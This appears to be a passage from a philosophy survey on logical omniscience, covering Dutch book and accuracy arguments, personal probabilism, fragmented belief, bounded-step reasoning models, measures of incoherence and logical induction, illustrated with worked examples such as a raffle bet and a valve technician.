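1. An agent with credence p in a proposition should pay any price below $10p for a bet that pays $10 if the proposition is true, and should sell such a bet at any price above $10p.
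2. If the agent's credences violate the axioms, some set of bets that it should accept one by one will lose it money in every possible world.
3. Refusing them all would have left the agent better off in every possible world, and it is irrational to choose an option when another is better in all of them.
4. Credences that require irrational choices are irrational.

The second argument, which James Joyce published in 1998, does not involve money. It scores a set of credences by their distance from the truth, counting a truth as 1 and a falsehood as 0. One such score is the sum of the squared distances. Squared distance is a suitable measure because an agent with any given credence expects that credence to score better than any other. If credences violate the axioms, some alternative set is closer to the truth in every possible world. Joyce concludes that holding such credences is irrational,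 because others are certain to be more accurate.

Suppose a woman hears two tips about a raffle. She has credence 0.6 that the winning number is a multiple of 111 (call this A), based on the first tip, and credence 0.5 that it is a multiple of 37 (B), based on the second, which she trusts less. Since 111 is 3 × 37, A entails B, but she has not noticed. She buys a $10 bet on A for $5.90 and sells a $10 bet on B for $5.10, and both trades seem favorable to her. The table shows the outcomes of these bets and compares the squared error of her credences with the squared error of assigning 0.55 to each proposition.

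| Case | Result of the bets | Error of 0.6 and 0.5 | Error of 0.55 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | −$0.80 | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| Only B true | −$10.80 | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Neither true | −$0.80 | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Only A true | +$9.20 | 0.410 | 0.505 |

In the first three cases she loses money, and the alternative credences are more accurate than hers. The same trick works on anyone who is more confident of a claim than of something it entails. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) shows that if such a person trades at exactly the prices her credences make fair, her loss per dollar staked is at least the gap between the two credences.

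The fourth case is mathematically impossible, so both arguments leave it out. If it is included, she no longer faces a sure loss, and 0.55 is no longer guaranteed to be more accurate.

### Which possibilities count

Both arguments therefore depend on the set of worlds in which one option has to be worse than another before choosing it is irrational. Hacking saw this in the betting argument, and Pettigrew extends the point to accuracy. (He does not endorse the betting argument, but regards it as one of the main reasons people accept omniscience.)

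Pettigrew considers different sets of worlds. If only the actual world counted, anyone who chose an option that turned out worse would be irrational, which confuses the rational choice with the best one. If the set were limited to worlds that are possible given the real identities of things, someone who had never learned that the activist Stokely Carmichael was also Kwame Ture would be irrational for treating them as two people, even though she has had no chance to rule that possibility out. The same complaint can be made about restricting the set to logically possible worlds, since someone may not have reasoned long enough to rule out the impossible ones.

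Hacking answers that only personal possibilities count. In Pettigrew's version, a world is personally possible for an agent at a time if the agent has not yet ruled it out by observing, remembering or reasoning. If one option is worse than another in every personally possible world, it is worse even from the agent's own limited point of view, so it is fair to call choosing it irrational.

The mathematics of the two arguments carries over unchanged. Each world can be written as a list of ones and zeros that shows which propositions are true in it. An agent's credences satisfy the requirements of both arguments exactly when they are a weighted average of the lists for the worlds counted as possible. If these are the logically possible worlds, the condition is equivalent to obeying the probability axioms. If they are the personally possible worlds, it is a weaker norm that Pettigrew calls Personal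 Probabilism.

The woman at the raffle satisfies this norm. Her credences of 0.6 and 0.5 are the weighted average with 0.5 on "both true", 0.4 on "neither true" and 0.1 on the impossible case. Once she notices that 111 is 3 × 37, she rules that case out. No weights on the remaining three cases produce her credences, so she has to change her credences.

The norm becomes stricter as an agent learns more logic. In Pettigrew's example, an agent has credences in A, B and C, where C is in fact the disjunction "A or B". At first the agent has noticed no connection between them. All eight combinations of truth and falsehood are open, so any credences between 0 and 1 are allowed, including more confidence in A than in "A or B". When the agent recognises C as the disjunction, four combinations are ruled out, and its credence in C must be at least as high as its credence in A and in B, and no higher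 than the sum of the two. If it then discovers that A and B are incompatible, its credence in C must equal that sum, as the usual axiom requires.

Credences can also change in an orderly way when the agent rules out a possibility. Suppose that at the middle stage of the example the agent has credence 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. Only one set of weights gives these figures: 2/12 on both A and B being true, 1/12 on A alone, 6/12 on B alone and 3/12 on neither. Now a calculation shows that A and B cannot both be true. The agent drops that case and scales up the other weights until they sum to 1, which brings its credences to 1/10, 3/5 and 7/10. Pettigrew proves that an agent who plans to update in any other way is vulnerable to a set of bets, some offered before the calculation and some after, that together lose money in every personally possible world. This rule covers learning by pure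 calculation, which conditionalisation on evidence could not. If the agent has credences in fewer propositions, several sets of weights may fit, and then the rule doesn't determine the new credences.

Sinan Dogramaci objects that a norm like this is empty, because for any proposition there could be someone who has not ruled out that it is false. Pettigrew replies that the norm can still constrain each person. He has proved "if p then q, so if not q then not p" many times in front of students, so the norm requires him to be certain of it. If he slipped and had a credence of 0.5 in it, he would be irrational, even though a beginner could rationally be unsure.

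Another objection is that a proposition might be true in all of an agent's personal possibilities without the agent realising it. Pettigrew says this cannot happen, because the agent's own thinking ruled the other possibilities out. That seems too quick. If the student has written T in all four rows but has not yet looked down the column, she has dealt with every way the formula could be false but may not have put the results together. Whether she has ruled out its being false depends on what "ruling out" means. Pettigrew deliberately leaves that open, as Bayesians usually leave open how evidence reaches an agent, and there may be no tidy answer. Schwarz observes that standard Bayesianism treats all of an agent's information as instantly accessible, and he doubts that a more realistic model could avoid describing how the agent's mind stores and retrieves what it knows.

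The gap is serious for safe action. An agent that has noticed few logical connections has so many possibilities open that hardly any act is guaranteed safe in all of them. Models that build in some logical competence try to prevent this. An agent that reasons badly instead rules out too many possibilities. Pettigrew suggests, as one way to fill in the account, that a possibility is ruled out when a reliable process excludes it. But reliable processes sometimes go wrong, and a mistaken proof may exclude the actual possibility. An act could then be safe in every personal possibility and still cause an accident.

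### Omniscience as an ideal

Some philosophers keep the requirement but say it was never meant for people as they are. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, argues that ideal rationality requires certainty of all logical truths but not of all empirical ones. He has to explain why the requirement covers only logical truths because, as Richard Foley objected, knowing every empirical fact would be an equally good ideal.

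Smithies imagines a demon that feeds someone false sensory experiences. The victim is wrong about nearly everything but may be perfectly rational. If the demon instead makes contradictions seem true, the victim becomes less rational. Smithies also uses David Christensen's example of two hikers, Kelly and Cherry. Kelly knows that she is near a grizzly cub and that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger. Cherry knows only the second fact. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen thinks that removing every mistake like Kelly's would lead to logical omniscience.

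The example shows that some logical ignorance is a failure of rationality, but not that all of it is. Kelly could reach the conclusion in one easy step, whereas calculating a remote digit of π may not be worth the effort. Pettigrew can criticise Kelly too, because he holds that an agent should reason whenever it expects the benefit to outweigh the effort, and her inference would take almost none.

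Smithies answers the complaint that nobody can be logically omniscient by arguing that an ideal need not be attainable. We can judge chess players against perfect play, and a chef ought to make delicious food even if he can't. But Smithies accepts that ordinary judgments of rationality follow a different standard. In another of Christensen's examples, someone who has proved a fairly complex theorem and checked the proof several times is offered a bet of her house against a nickel that the proof is correct. If the house is worth $300,000, the bet has a positive expected payoff only if the chance of a mistake is below one in six million. Smithies says she should refuse the bet by ordinary standards, even though by ideal standards she should be certain of the theorem and accept.

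By his ordinary standard, a person should consider the options she could take on the basis of good enough reasoning and choose the one that ranks highest in the ideal ranking. This is different from getting as close as possible to the ideal credences. If she has a mixed list of 50 theorems and 50 negations of theorems and cannot tell them apart, she should have credence 0.5 in each, although guessing boldly might by luck bring her closer to the ideal. He compares this to the case of a squash player who has been thrashed and is furious. Ideally, the player would shake his opponent's hand, but if he is likely to hit his opponent with the racquet instead, he should leave the court.

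This gets the examples right but gives little help to someone who has to act at once. Reasoning good enough for an even bet on a theorem is not good enough for staking a house against a nickel. Whether it is good enough depends on how likely a mistake is and how bad it would be, so she needs a credence that her conclusion is wrong to apply the ordinary standard. Under the ideal, she cannot have such a credence about a logical truth. The technician's 5% credence that opening the valve was harmful is of this kind.

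Philosophers also dispute whether even a flawless reasoner should always stay certain of logical truths. Suppose such an agent receives strong but misleading evidence that a drug has impaired its logic. In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, Skipper argues that ignoring that evidence would be dogmatic, so logical omniscience can conflict with the requirement to proportion belief to evidence. He argues that Smithies's position leads the agent to irrationally credit itself with good luck.

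Pettigrew defends a version of the ideal differently, using a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by taking free information before a decision, and expects to do better if the information might change its choice. Logical information is free for an agent with no limits on computing or memory, so Pettigrew concludes that such an agent should acquire all of it. Empirical evidence still takes that agent effort to collect, which explains the asymmetry Smithies wanted. No physical agent meets the condition, and faster hardware would not be enough, since no algorithm can decide for every formula of first-order logic whether it is a logical truth. For agents with limits, the theorem implies only that more calculation would be worth having if it were free, which doesn't settle what they should do when time runs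 out.

A more modest defence treats omniscience as a simplification. Yap (2014), in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, likens objecting to logically omniscient agents in formal models of knowledge to objecting to frictionless planes in physics, which suit some problems and not others. The comparison is reasonable, but a frictionless model is unsuitable for designing brakes. Similarly, a model that leaves out unfinished and mistaken calculations is unsuitable for studying accidents that such calculations could cause.

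Good also had a way to keep the axioms while allowing uncertainty about mathematics. The agent replaces the mathematical question with a question about an accomplice who knows the answer. For example, she asks whether the accomplice has written down a 7, rather than whether the digit of π is 7. Whether the accomplice wrote a 7 is a contingent matter, so she can coherently give it credence 1/10.

The difficulty comes when she uses this credence to bet on the digit itself. Suppose the digit is 3. If she is certain that the accomplice wrote down the correct digit, coherence requires her to be certain that he wrote a 3, because he wrote a 3 in every logically possible world where he wrote the correct digit. If she is 99% sure that he was right, she must be at least 99% sure that he wrote a 3. If she instead keeps a credence of 1/10 for each digit he might have written, her credence that he was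 right can be at most 1/10. She could also have no credence about whether he was right. Either way, the theory gives her no reason to value a bet on the digit as highly as a bet on his note. The technician could likewise have a coherent 0.95 credence that an engineer who had traced the wiring would call the valve harmless, but the effect of opening it depends on the wiring.

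## Degrees of belief for agents with limited logical ability

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) uses the following case to show that the standard model is incomplete. Professor Moriarty has set John Watson a hard logic problem and will explode a bomb unless Watson answers it correctly by noon. Watson has never thought about the problem, and experienced logicians need hours to solve it. Seconds before noon, he learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Reading the note takes slightly more effort than answering without it. It is plainly reasonable for Watson to read the note. But in the model he is already certain of the answer, so reading the note takes effort and gains him nothing, and he must answer without it to maximise expected utility.

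A better theory would excuse Watson for not knowing the answer, but it is difficult to excuse ignorance of hard consequences without also excusing ignorance of obvious ones. If he is more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, he has made a mistake that anyone who understands "and" should avoid. Hacking's personal possibilities excuse both kinds of ignorance, since an agent that has ruled nothing out may hold almost any credences.

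### Chains of obvious steps

A natural proposal is that a rational agent's credences must respect the obvious entailments and need not respect the others. Elga and Rayo prove that no single credence function can work this way. Let q give each sentence a credence, and do not assume that q obeys the probability axioms. It respects the entailment from A to B when q(A) ≤ q(B). Now take a chain of sentences A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, each of which obviously entails the next. If q respects every link, then

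q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

and so q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ). A long proof can reach a surprising conclusion by steps that are each obvious, so a function that respects all the obvious entailments has to respect some very hard ones too. It doesn't matter where we draw the line around "obvious", provided that hard proofs break down into obvious steps.

Skipper and Bjerring's *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* gives a parallel argument about possibilities, representing a way things might be as a list of sentences. If the list contains A but not B, a distant consequence of A, then the proof from A to B has a first line that is missing from the list. That line follows by one easy step from lines on the list. A list that contains all its easy consequences therefore contains all its consequences.

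If we dropped all logical requirements, we would also have trouble saying what an agent should do. Suppose a pianist is choosing which left-hand finger to press a key with. Her ring finger is the second from the left and the fourth from the right. If equivalent sentences can have different credences, "use the second finger from the left" and "use the fourth finger from the right" may have different expected utilities, though they describe the same act. Elga and Rayo don't think this problem is insoluble, but a decision theory for incoherent agents has to say which description to use when calculating expected utility, and why.

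### Fragmented states of mind

Elga and Rayo break the chain by giving the agent several credence functions. Suppose two people doing a crossword need a six-letter word ending in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but one writes in DREA at once and the other is stuck. Only the first can access the information for this purpose.

An access table records which information a person can use in which situations. Each row pairs a choice condition, a type of situation in which she might have to choose, with a coherent probability function. The stuck solver's table has one row for working on the puzzle with "dreamt" in mind and another for working on it without "dreamt" in mind. Her credence that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling is high in the first row and low in the second. In each condition, she should maximise expected utility according to that row's probability function.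 The standard agent is the special case in which the table has only one row.

Since every row is coherent, it may seem that the table leaves no room for logical ignorance. Elga and Rayo treat such ignorance as uncertainty about which sentences are true. There are possible worlds where people use "and" differently, and in some of them "S and W" is true and "S" is false. An agent who has not ruled these worlds out can be unsure about a complicated sentence that logic settles. A competent agent rules them out for the sentences she is attending to. If she is attending to A and B, her credences in that condition must satisfy

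P(not-A) = 1 − P(A)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

P(A and B) ≤ P(A) and P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

She may miss any connection that involves sentences she is not attending to. Every obvious step of a long proof must appear somewhere in her table, but no single row has to contain them all, so the inequalities need not form a chain. This fits the case of the logician Gottlob Frege, who understood the mathematical system he had invented but didn't realise that it was inconsistent. Each obvious inference in it was available to him in some condition, but the one that exposed the contradiction became available only when Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the relevant case.

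Reasoning brings the pieces together. When the agent attends to some sentences, all the rows of her table conditionalise on the logical information that becomes obvious. Suppose Moriarty has an associate offer Watson a £5 bet that pays £100 if this sentence is true:

((S and not-W) or S) and (not-(W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

The first half is true only if S is true, and the second half only if W is true and S is false, so the sentence is a contradiction. Watson doesn't see this at first, so the bet looks good to him if his credence in the sentence is above 1/20. But he can also think about part of the sentence before deciding. He attends to "S" and "not-W", then to "S and not-W" and "S", and finds that the first half is equivalent to S. A few more steps bring his credence in the whole sentence to zero in every row, and he turns the bet down. Choosing what to think about next is an act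 with an expected utility, so it would be irrational for Watson to decide immediately if he expects more utility from thinking first.

The coherence condition is sometimes too strict. Elga and Rayo credit Sinan Dogramaci with the example of a poker player who has credence 4/52 that the next card is an ace, 13/52 that it is a heart and 1/52 that it is both. If she is attending to "ace" and "heart", the condition requires her credence in "ace or heart" to be exactly 16/52, though few of us would call her irrational for not doing the sum. Elga and Rayo accept this as a limitation of a simple model. They expect that what is obvious to real people is too messy to capture in a concise formula.

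A more serious objection concerns how narrowly to define the choice conditions. If they are very narrow, the table only lists what the person does on each occasion, so it would fit any behaviour without explaining it. If they are very broad, the table no longer distinguishes the two crossword solvers. Elga and Rayo propose the usual trade-off between fit and simplicity: the table should capture as many of the person's rational dispositions as possible while still describing them systematically. They allow that different purposes may call for different tables. This may be good enough for explaining behaviour, but it is less satisfactory for judging a particular act. Two reasonable tables can assign the agent different credences at the same moment, so whether she counts as having chosen rationally can depend on which table is used.

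### Rules for how credences change

Skipper and Bjerring keep a single credence function and constrain how reasoning can change it. They fix a set of inference rules and a number n of steps the agent can perform. Premises n-entail a conclusion if the agent can reach it from them by applying the rules at most n times. Suppose the only rule lets the agent infer either part of a conjunction. Then she can get from "(A and B) and (A and B)" to "A and B" in one step, and from "A and B" to A in one step, but getting from the first sentence to A takes two. Chaining short inferences therefore doesn't create demands beyond the agent's ability, because a proof with 1,000 one-step links takes 1,000 steps, and an agent who can perform only ten isn't required to follow it.

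The model represents credences by giving probabilities to lists of sentences, which may be incomplete or contradictory. The agent's credence in B is the total probability of the lists that contain B. After a suitable n-step process of reasoning, her credence in B is the total probability of the lists that n-entail B. If A n-entails B, then every list containing A also n-entails B, so she can raise her credence in B to at least the credence she had in A. She may still be ignorant of anything that takes her more than n steps to work out.

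This describes what the agent could come to think, but it gives no grounds for criticising what she thinks now. Someone who is more confident of "sunny and windy" than of "sunny" is one step from correcting herself, but the model doesn't require her to take that step.

*Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Dogramaci, 2018) proposes rules for the credences of thinkers who are not logically omniscient. If you are considering two claims, or ought to be, and are in a position to know that the first is not true unless the second is, the rules require you to raise your credence in the second or lower your credence in the first until the second is at least as high. Nobody is in a position to know a remote theorem without a proof, so ignorance of it is excusable. But Kelly, a hiker near a grizzly cub, ought to be considering whether she is in danger, and she can easily know that she is. You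 have no duty to draw pointless inferences, such as "birds fly or the moon is cheese" from "birds fly", because they would only clutter your mind.

These rules give the right results in the examples, but they rely on the phrase "in a position to know", which Dogramaci does not analyse. The number n is less arbitrary, since we could estimate it by timing people as they work through proofs. Skipper and Bjerring do not specify either the number or the rules, so anyone using the model to predict what a particular person can work out would have to choose both first. One step with long formulas may also take far more effort than one with short formulas.

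### Limiting the sentences

Another way to excuse an agent is to require coherence only relative to a limited set of sentences, the ones she has credences in. Haim Gaifman does this in a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, and counts only the proofs that stay inside the set. Suppose A obviously entails B and B obviously entails C, but the only proof from A to C goes through B. If the set contains A and C but not B, the agent may be more confident of A than of C, but adding B to the set rules this out. Elga and Rayo took the idea for their local coherence condition from this work. The weak point is again the choice of set. If it includes every line of a very long proof, the agent has to respect the result, even if she has never put the lines in order.

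Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), approaches the subject through a case from the history of science. In 1915 Einstein supported his theory of gravity with an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that, on the Bayesian account, the anomaly should not have changed Einstein's confidence in the theory. If Einstein was already certain of the evidence e, then Cr(e) = 1, and his credence in the theory h given e was equal to his credence in h. Garber replies that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that h entails e. The standard model leaves out this discovery because it assumes that agents are logically omniscient, and such an agent would have known from the start that h entails e.

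To let an agent make such discoveries, Garber gives her credences only in the sentences that matter for the problem she is working on, and treats "h entails e" as one more basic sentence with no internal structure. Coherence now rules out only bets that lose on every assignment of truth and falsehood to the basic sentences. Some of these assignments make "h entails e" false, so she can be unsure of it. Garber adds one condition to make the sentence behave like a claim about entailment:

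Cr(A and B and "A entails B") = Cr(A and "A entails B")

The agent gives zero credence to the possibility that A and "A entails B" are both true while B is false. When she discovers that h entails e, she conditionalises on it as she would on any other evidence.

Suppose a physicist is certain of e and has credence 0.15 that h is true and entails e, 0.05 that h is true and does not entail e, 0.25 that h is false and entails e, and 0.55 that h is false and does not. Her credence in h is 0.2, and it rises to 0.15/0.40, or 0.375, when she learns that h entails e. But if we swap the first two figures, her credence in h starts at 0.2 and falls to 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17. Both sets of credences satisfy Garber's condition, so the condition allows the discovery to support the theory but does not guarantee that it will. Others have since tried to close this gap. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style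 solutions to the problem of old evidence* judges two of the later attempts "either unsound or under-motivated", and Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no approach of this type can solve the problem.

Garber considered and rejected a simpler rule, under which an agent who learns that h entails e only has to make her credences coherent again. She could lower her credence in h, raise her credence in "h and e", or raise both to the same level, so the rule doesn't determine what happens to h. The rule would change nothing in Einstein's case, because he was already certain of e. Dogramaci's instruction to raise one credence or lower the other leaves the same choice open.

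As a model of limited reasoners, Garber's is too strict in one way and too lax in another. Skipper and Bjerring repeat Ellery Eells's objection that the agent must still be certain of every truth built from her basic sentences with "and", "or" and "not", however complicated it is. She would see through Moriarty's bet immediately. We could avoid this by treating his whole sentence as a basic one, but then she would see no connection between it and S or W. What she knows therefore depends on how the theorist sets up the problem. The model is too lax because, as Garber proves, his conditions let her be uncertain of nearly every sentence of the form "A entails B", including "A entails A".

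### States inferred from choices

In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, Lipman (1999) tries to infer what an agent considers possible from her choices instead of stipulating it. For example, someone is offered either $100 or a box, and is told that the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and otherwise contains $200. If the digit is not 1, the box contains $200 in every consistent state, so the standard model predicts that she will take it. A cautious person who can't compute the digit might take the $100, which would reveal that she thinks the box may be empty.

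We could add impossible states to Savage's theory from the outset, but then the agent would have to rank a much larger set of acts. She would also need sensible preferences after receiving impossible news, for example that the first of three envelopes holds $10 more than the second, the second $10 more than the third, and the third $10 more than the first. Lipman avoids both demands by starting with consistent states and the agent's preferences after receiving each consistent set of information. If she has the same preferences after receiving either of two logically equivalent sets, he counts her as recognising the equivalence. If her preferences differ, he adds impossible states in which one set is true and the other is not.

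Lipman proves that a suitable enlarged set of states exists if and only if the agent's responses to information satisfy two conditions. First, if she learns from information I everything she would learn from J, and from J everything she would learn from K, then she must learn from I everything she would learn from K. Second, if she learns each of several facts from I, she must also learn their conjunction from I. With some mild further assumptions, her choices then maximise expected utility over the enlarged set.

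An agent may satisfy these conditions without recognising any equivalence between different pieces of information, so they are better for describing people than for setting a standard of competence. But they exclude one of the most ordinary kinds of limited agent. As Lipman notes, someone with a fixed amount of time might be able to deduce J from I, and K from J, but not K from I. Such an agent breaks the first condition, and is exactly the kind that Skipper and Bjerring's n-step model describes.

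The enlarged set of states is also not unique. In one version of his proof, Lipman makes all the states equally probable and fits the agent's choices by adjusting what each act yields in the impossible states. This represents her choices correctly, but the probabilities need not measure how likely she thinks anything is. An act could pass a safety threshold under one representation of her choices and fail it under another that fits them equally well.

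### Degrees of incoherence

Some writers keep the full requirement of coherence and measure how far an agent falls short of it. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane measure how much someone could be sure of winning from the agent, relative to the size of the bets. The woman at the raffle has credence 0.6 in A and 0.5 in B, although A entails B. At prices that match her credences, she pays $6 for a $10 bet on A and sells a $10 bet on B for $5, and she loses at least $1 overall. The most she could lose on the two bets taken separately is $6 + $5 = $11, so her rate of sure loss is 1/11, or about 9%. If we divide by the total stakes of $20 instead, the rate is 5%.

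Other measures use the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones, which for her are 0.55 and 0.55. Julia Staffel argued in 2015 that we need a measure of the overall incoherence of a set of credences, and favoured one betting measure and a corresponding distance measure. Staffel and Glauber De Bona later showed that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always make credences more accurate. This gives a limited agent a reason to move towards full coherence even though she cannot reach it. She may be ignorant of any logical truth, but her score gets worse the more that ignorance distorts her credences.

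The choice of measure can reverse which of two sets of credences counts as more incoherent. For a remote digit of π, the only coherent credences are 1 in the correct digit and 0 in the other nine. Someone with credence 0.1 in each digit is off by 0.9 for the correct digit and by 0.1 for each of the others, a total of 1.8. Someone with credence 0 in all ten digits is off by only 1. If we add up absolute distances, it is less incoherent to rule out every digit than to be evenly unsure, which is absurd as advice. If we add up squared distances, the totals are in the sensible order, with 0.9 for being evenly unsure and 1 for ruling out every digit.

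How incoherent someone looks also depends on which of her credences we compare. Suppose she is certain of the premises of a 1,000-step proof but has credence 0.5 in its conclusion. Her credence can fall by only 0.0005 at each step, so she looks almost perfectly coherent until we compare the premises with the conclusion. She can't discover that larger gap without following the proof, so she would find it hard to follow a rule to keep her incoherence low.

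Staffel (2017), in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, argues that non-ideal agents do not always get the best results by forming new credences the way an ideal agent would.

### The valve again

Fragmentation gives a sensible account of the technician who has to open the valve or shut down the plant, but it makes her hard to predict. Suppose she remembers a detail of the diagram that strongly suggests opening is harmless, and that it comes to mind only if a colleague asks about a certain relay. Her access table might look like this:

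| Choice condition | Credence that opening is harmless | Expected utility of opening | Expected utility of shutting down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking only of similar plants | 0.95 | −40.5 | −5 |
| Asked about the relay | 0.999 | 8.99 | −5 |

She should shut down in the first condition and open the valve in the second. To prove which she will do, we need to know what will remind her of what, and we need to have drawn the table correctly. If we merged the two rows and gave her a single credence of 0.98, the same utilities would make it irrational to open the valve even after the colleague's question.

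In Skipper and Bjerring's model, we can prove that she will shut down whatever she thinks about. Suppose it takes at least 200 steps to work out from the diagram whether opening is harmless, and she has time for ten. She gives probability 0.95 to a list containing the diagram and "opening is harmless", and 0.05 to a list containing the diagram and "opening is not harmless". No ten steps lead from the second list to "opening is harmless", so her credence in that sentence is still 0.95 after any ten-step process of reasoning. (The model distinguishes this from what holds after some such process, which would not be enough for a guarantee.) If she maximises expected utility, she will therefore shut down. The proof works whether or not opening is harmless, but it requires an upper limit on how much she can work out, which is harder to establish than a lower limit.

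The model also takes the 0.95 as given. The technician got that figure from experience with similar plants, but nothing in the model requires her to use that experience. Another technician with the same experience and the same ten steps could have a credence of 0.999 and still satisfy the model, and she would open the valve. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, raise this objection to proposals that relax the entailment rule until the agent has a proof, because these proposals don't specify what credence she should have before then.

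## Learning to estimate the results of unfinished calculations

The technician is 95% sure that opening the valve is harmless, and a colleague with the same experience is 99.9% sure. We can't easily tell who is reasoning badly when each has made only one judgment, but we should be able to tell from their records after thousands of similar ones. Two theories assess agents this way, by how their estimates improve over an endless series of problems.

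### Prices on sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakens the requirement that the Dutch book argument places on an agent. Any limited agent will sometimes miss a logical connection, as the woman at the raffle did. The weaker requirement allows such mistakes as long as no efficient strategy can profit from them forever.

Time is divided into days, and a deductive process, such as a theorem prover, produces a growing list of proved sentences. On day n the agent gives each sentence φ a credence Pₙ(φ), which is also the price of a share in φ. The share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the agent must buy and sell shares at that price.

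A trader is a strategy that determines each day how many shares to buy or sell, given the prices so far. Working out the strategy for day n may take no longer than some fixed power of n. The size of each order must also vary continuously with the prices, so a trader can't buy eagerly at 49.99 cents and sell eagerly at 50. (Without this rule, some sentences about the market's own prices would have no stable price.)

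Before anyone knows which sentences are true, we value a trader's shares under every assignment of truth and falsehood that fits the published list and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings, across all days and all these assignments, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. Prices meet the logical induction criterion if no permitted trader exploits them. An agent whose prices meet this criterion is called a logical inductor.

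Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader risks 50 cents a day. Afterwards it gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is, it can buy ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. The shares cost $5 and are worth at least $10 once "φ or ψ" is on the list. The woman at the raffle would violate the criterion if an efficient trader could forever find mistakes in her prices like the one that lost her 80 cents, but a single such loss does not violate it.

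Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this criterion. Each day, it adds one more trader from a list of all the permitted traders. It runs each trader with a budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and shrinks any order that could take the trader over budget. It then multiplies the orders of the kth trader with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds them all up into one combined trader.

Next, the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices can be found by raising the price of whatever the trader buys and lowering the price of whatever it sells. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some prices are left unchanged by this adjustment. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. The algorithm approximates these prices closely enough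 that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, or at most $1 in total.

The budgets also ensure that the combined trader never loses more than $2. If the kth trader with budget b had holdings worth W, the combined trader's holdings would be worth at least 2^(−k−b)·W − 2. This must be less than 1, so W is less than 3 × 2^(k+b), and no trader can win without limit. But the limit can be very large. For the twentieth trader with a budget of $10, it is about $3.2 billion.

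### What a logical inductor learns

The main theorems follow from the criterion, usually by describing a trader that would exploit any prices for which the theorem failed. The simplest is that each price settles down:

P∞(φ) = the limit of Pₙ(φ) as n grows, which exists for every sentence φ.

If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are also coherent and give every theorem a credence of 1.

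An agent could achieve much of this by pricing everything at zero and waiting for proofs. But a logical inductor also has to anticipate proofs. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be theorems that a program can write down quickly, however long their proofs are. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1.

For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, though we can prove it for any one input by running the program. Once n is large enough, a logical inductor will be nearly sure by day n that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2, even if running the program on that input takes far longer than n days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

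Suppose a fraction p of the sentences in a sequence are true, and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence with a different fraction. Then the price Pₙ(φₙ) approaches p. If remote digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 0.1, the answer most people would give to Savage's problem about betting on such a digit. Unlike the n-step model, the criterion makes the agent use its experience of similar cases.

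The theorems on calibration compare prices with how often sentences turn out to be true. Let Tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is a theorem and 0 if its negation is. The average error over the first n sentences is

(1/n) · [(P₁(φ₁) − T₁) + … + (Pₙ(φₙ) − Tₙ)].

If this average converges, it converges to zero. The same holds for subsequences that an efficient method picks out. For example, if the fraction of true sentences among those priced near 0.8 converges, its limit is near 0.8.

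The fraction of true sentences need not converge. Suppose the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each cluster are either all true or all false, depending on whether some remote digit of π is even. An agent who can't predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of about 0.5. At the end of each cluster, that cluster contains about 90% of the sentences so far, so the fraction of true sentences keeps swinging between high and low values. In such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the average error comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again. A stronger theorem applies if the agent can find out how each prediction turned out before making the next.

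Logical inductors also come to trust their own later credences. If f(n) is a later day, then

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ[credence in φₙ on day f(n)] → 0,

where Eₙ is the agent's expectation on day n. If the technician satisfied this exactly, she couldn't be 95% sure now while expecting that an hour with the diagram would, on average, leave her 80% sure. A related theorem says roughly that

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least p.

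If she learned that the hour's work would leave her more than 99% sure, she should be at least 99% sure before doing it. The exact theorem replaces "more than p" with a condition that phases in gradually, because a sharp cut-off fails for some sentences about the agent's own later credences.

### Agents that test promises

A logical inductor has credences but doesn't make choices. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea directly to choices. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round, the agent picks one option and estimates the reward it will receive, then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never finds out what rewards the other options would have given.

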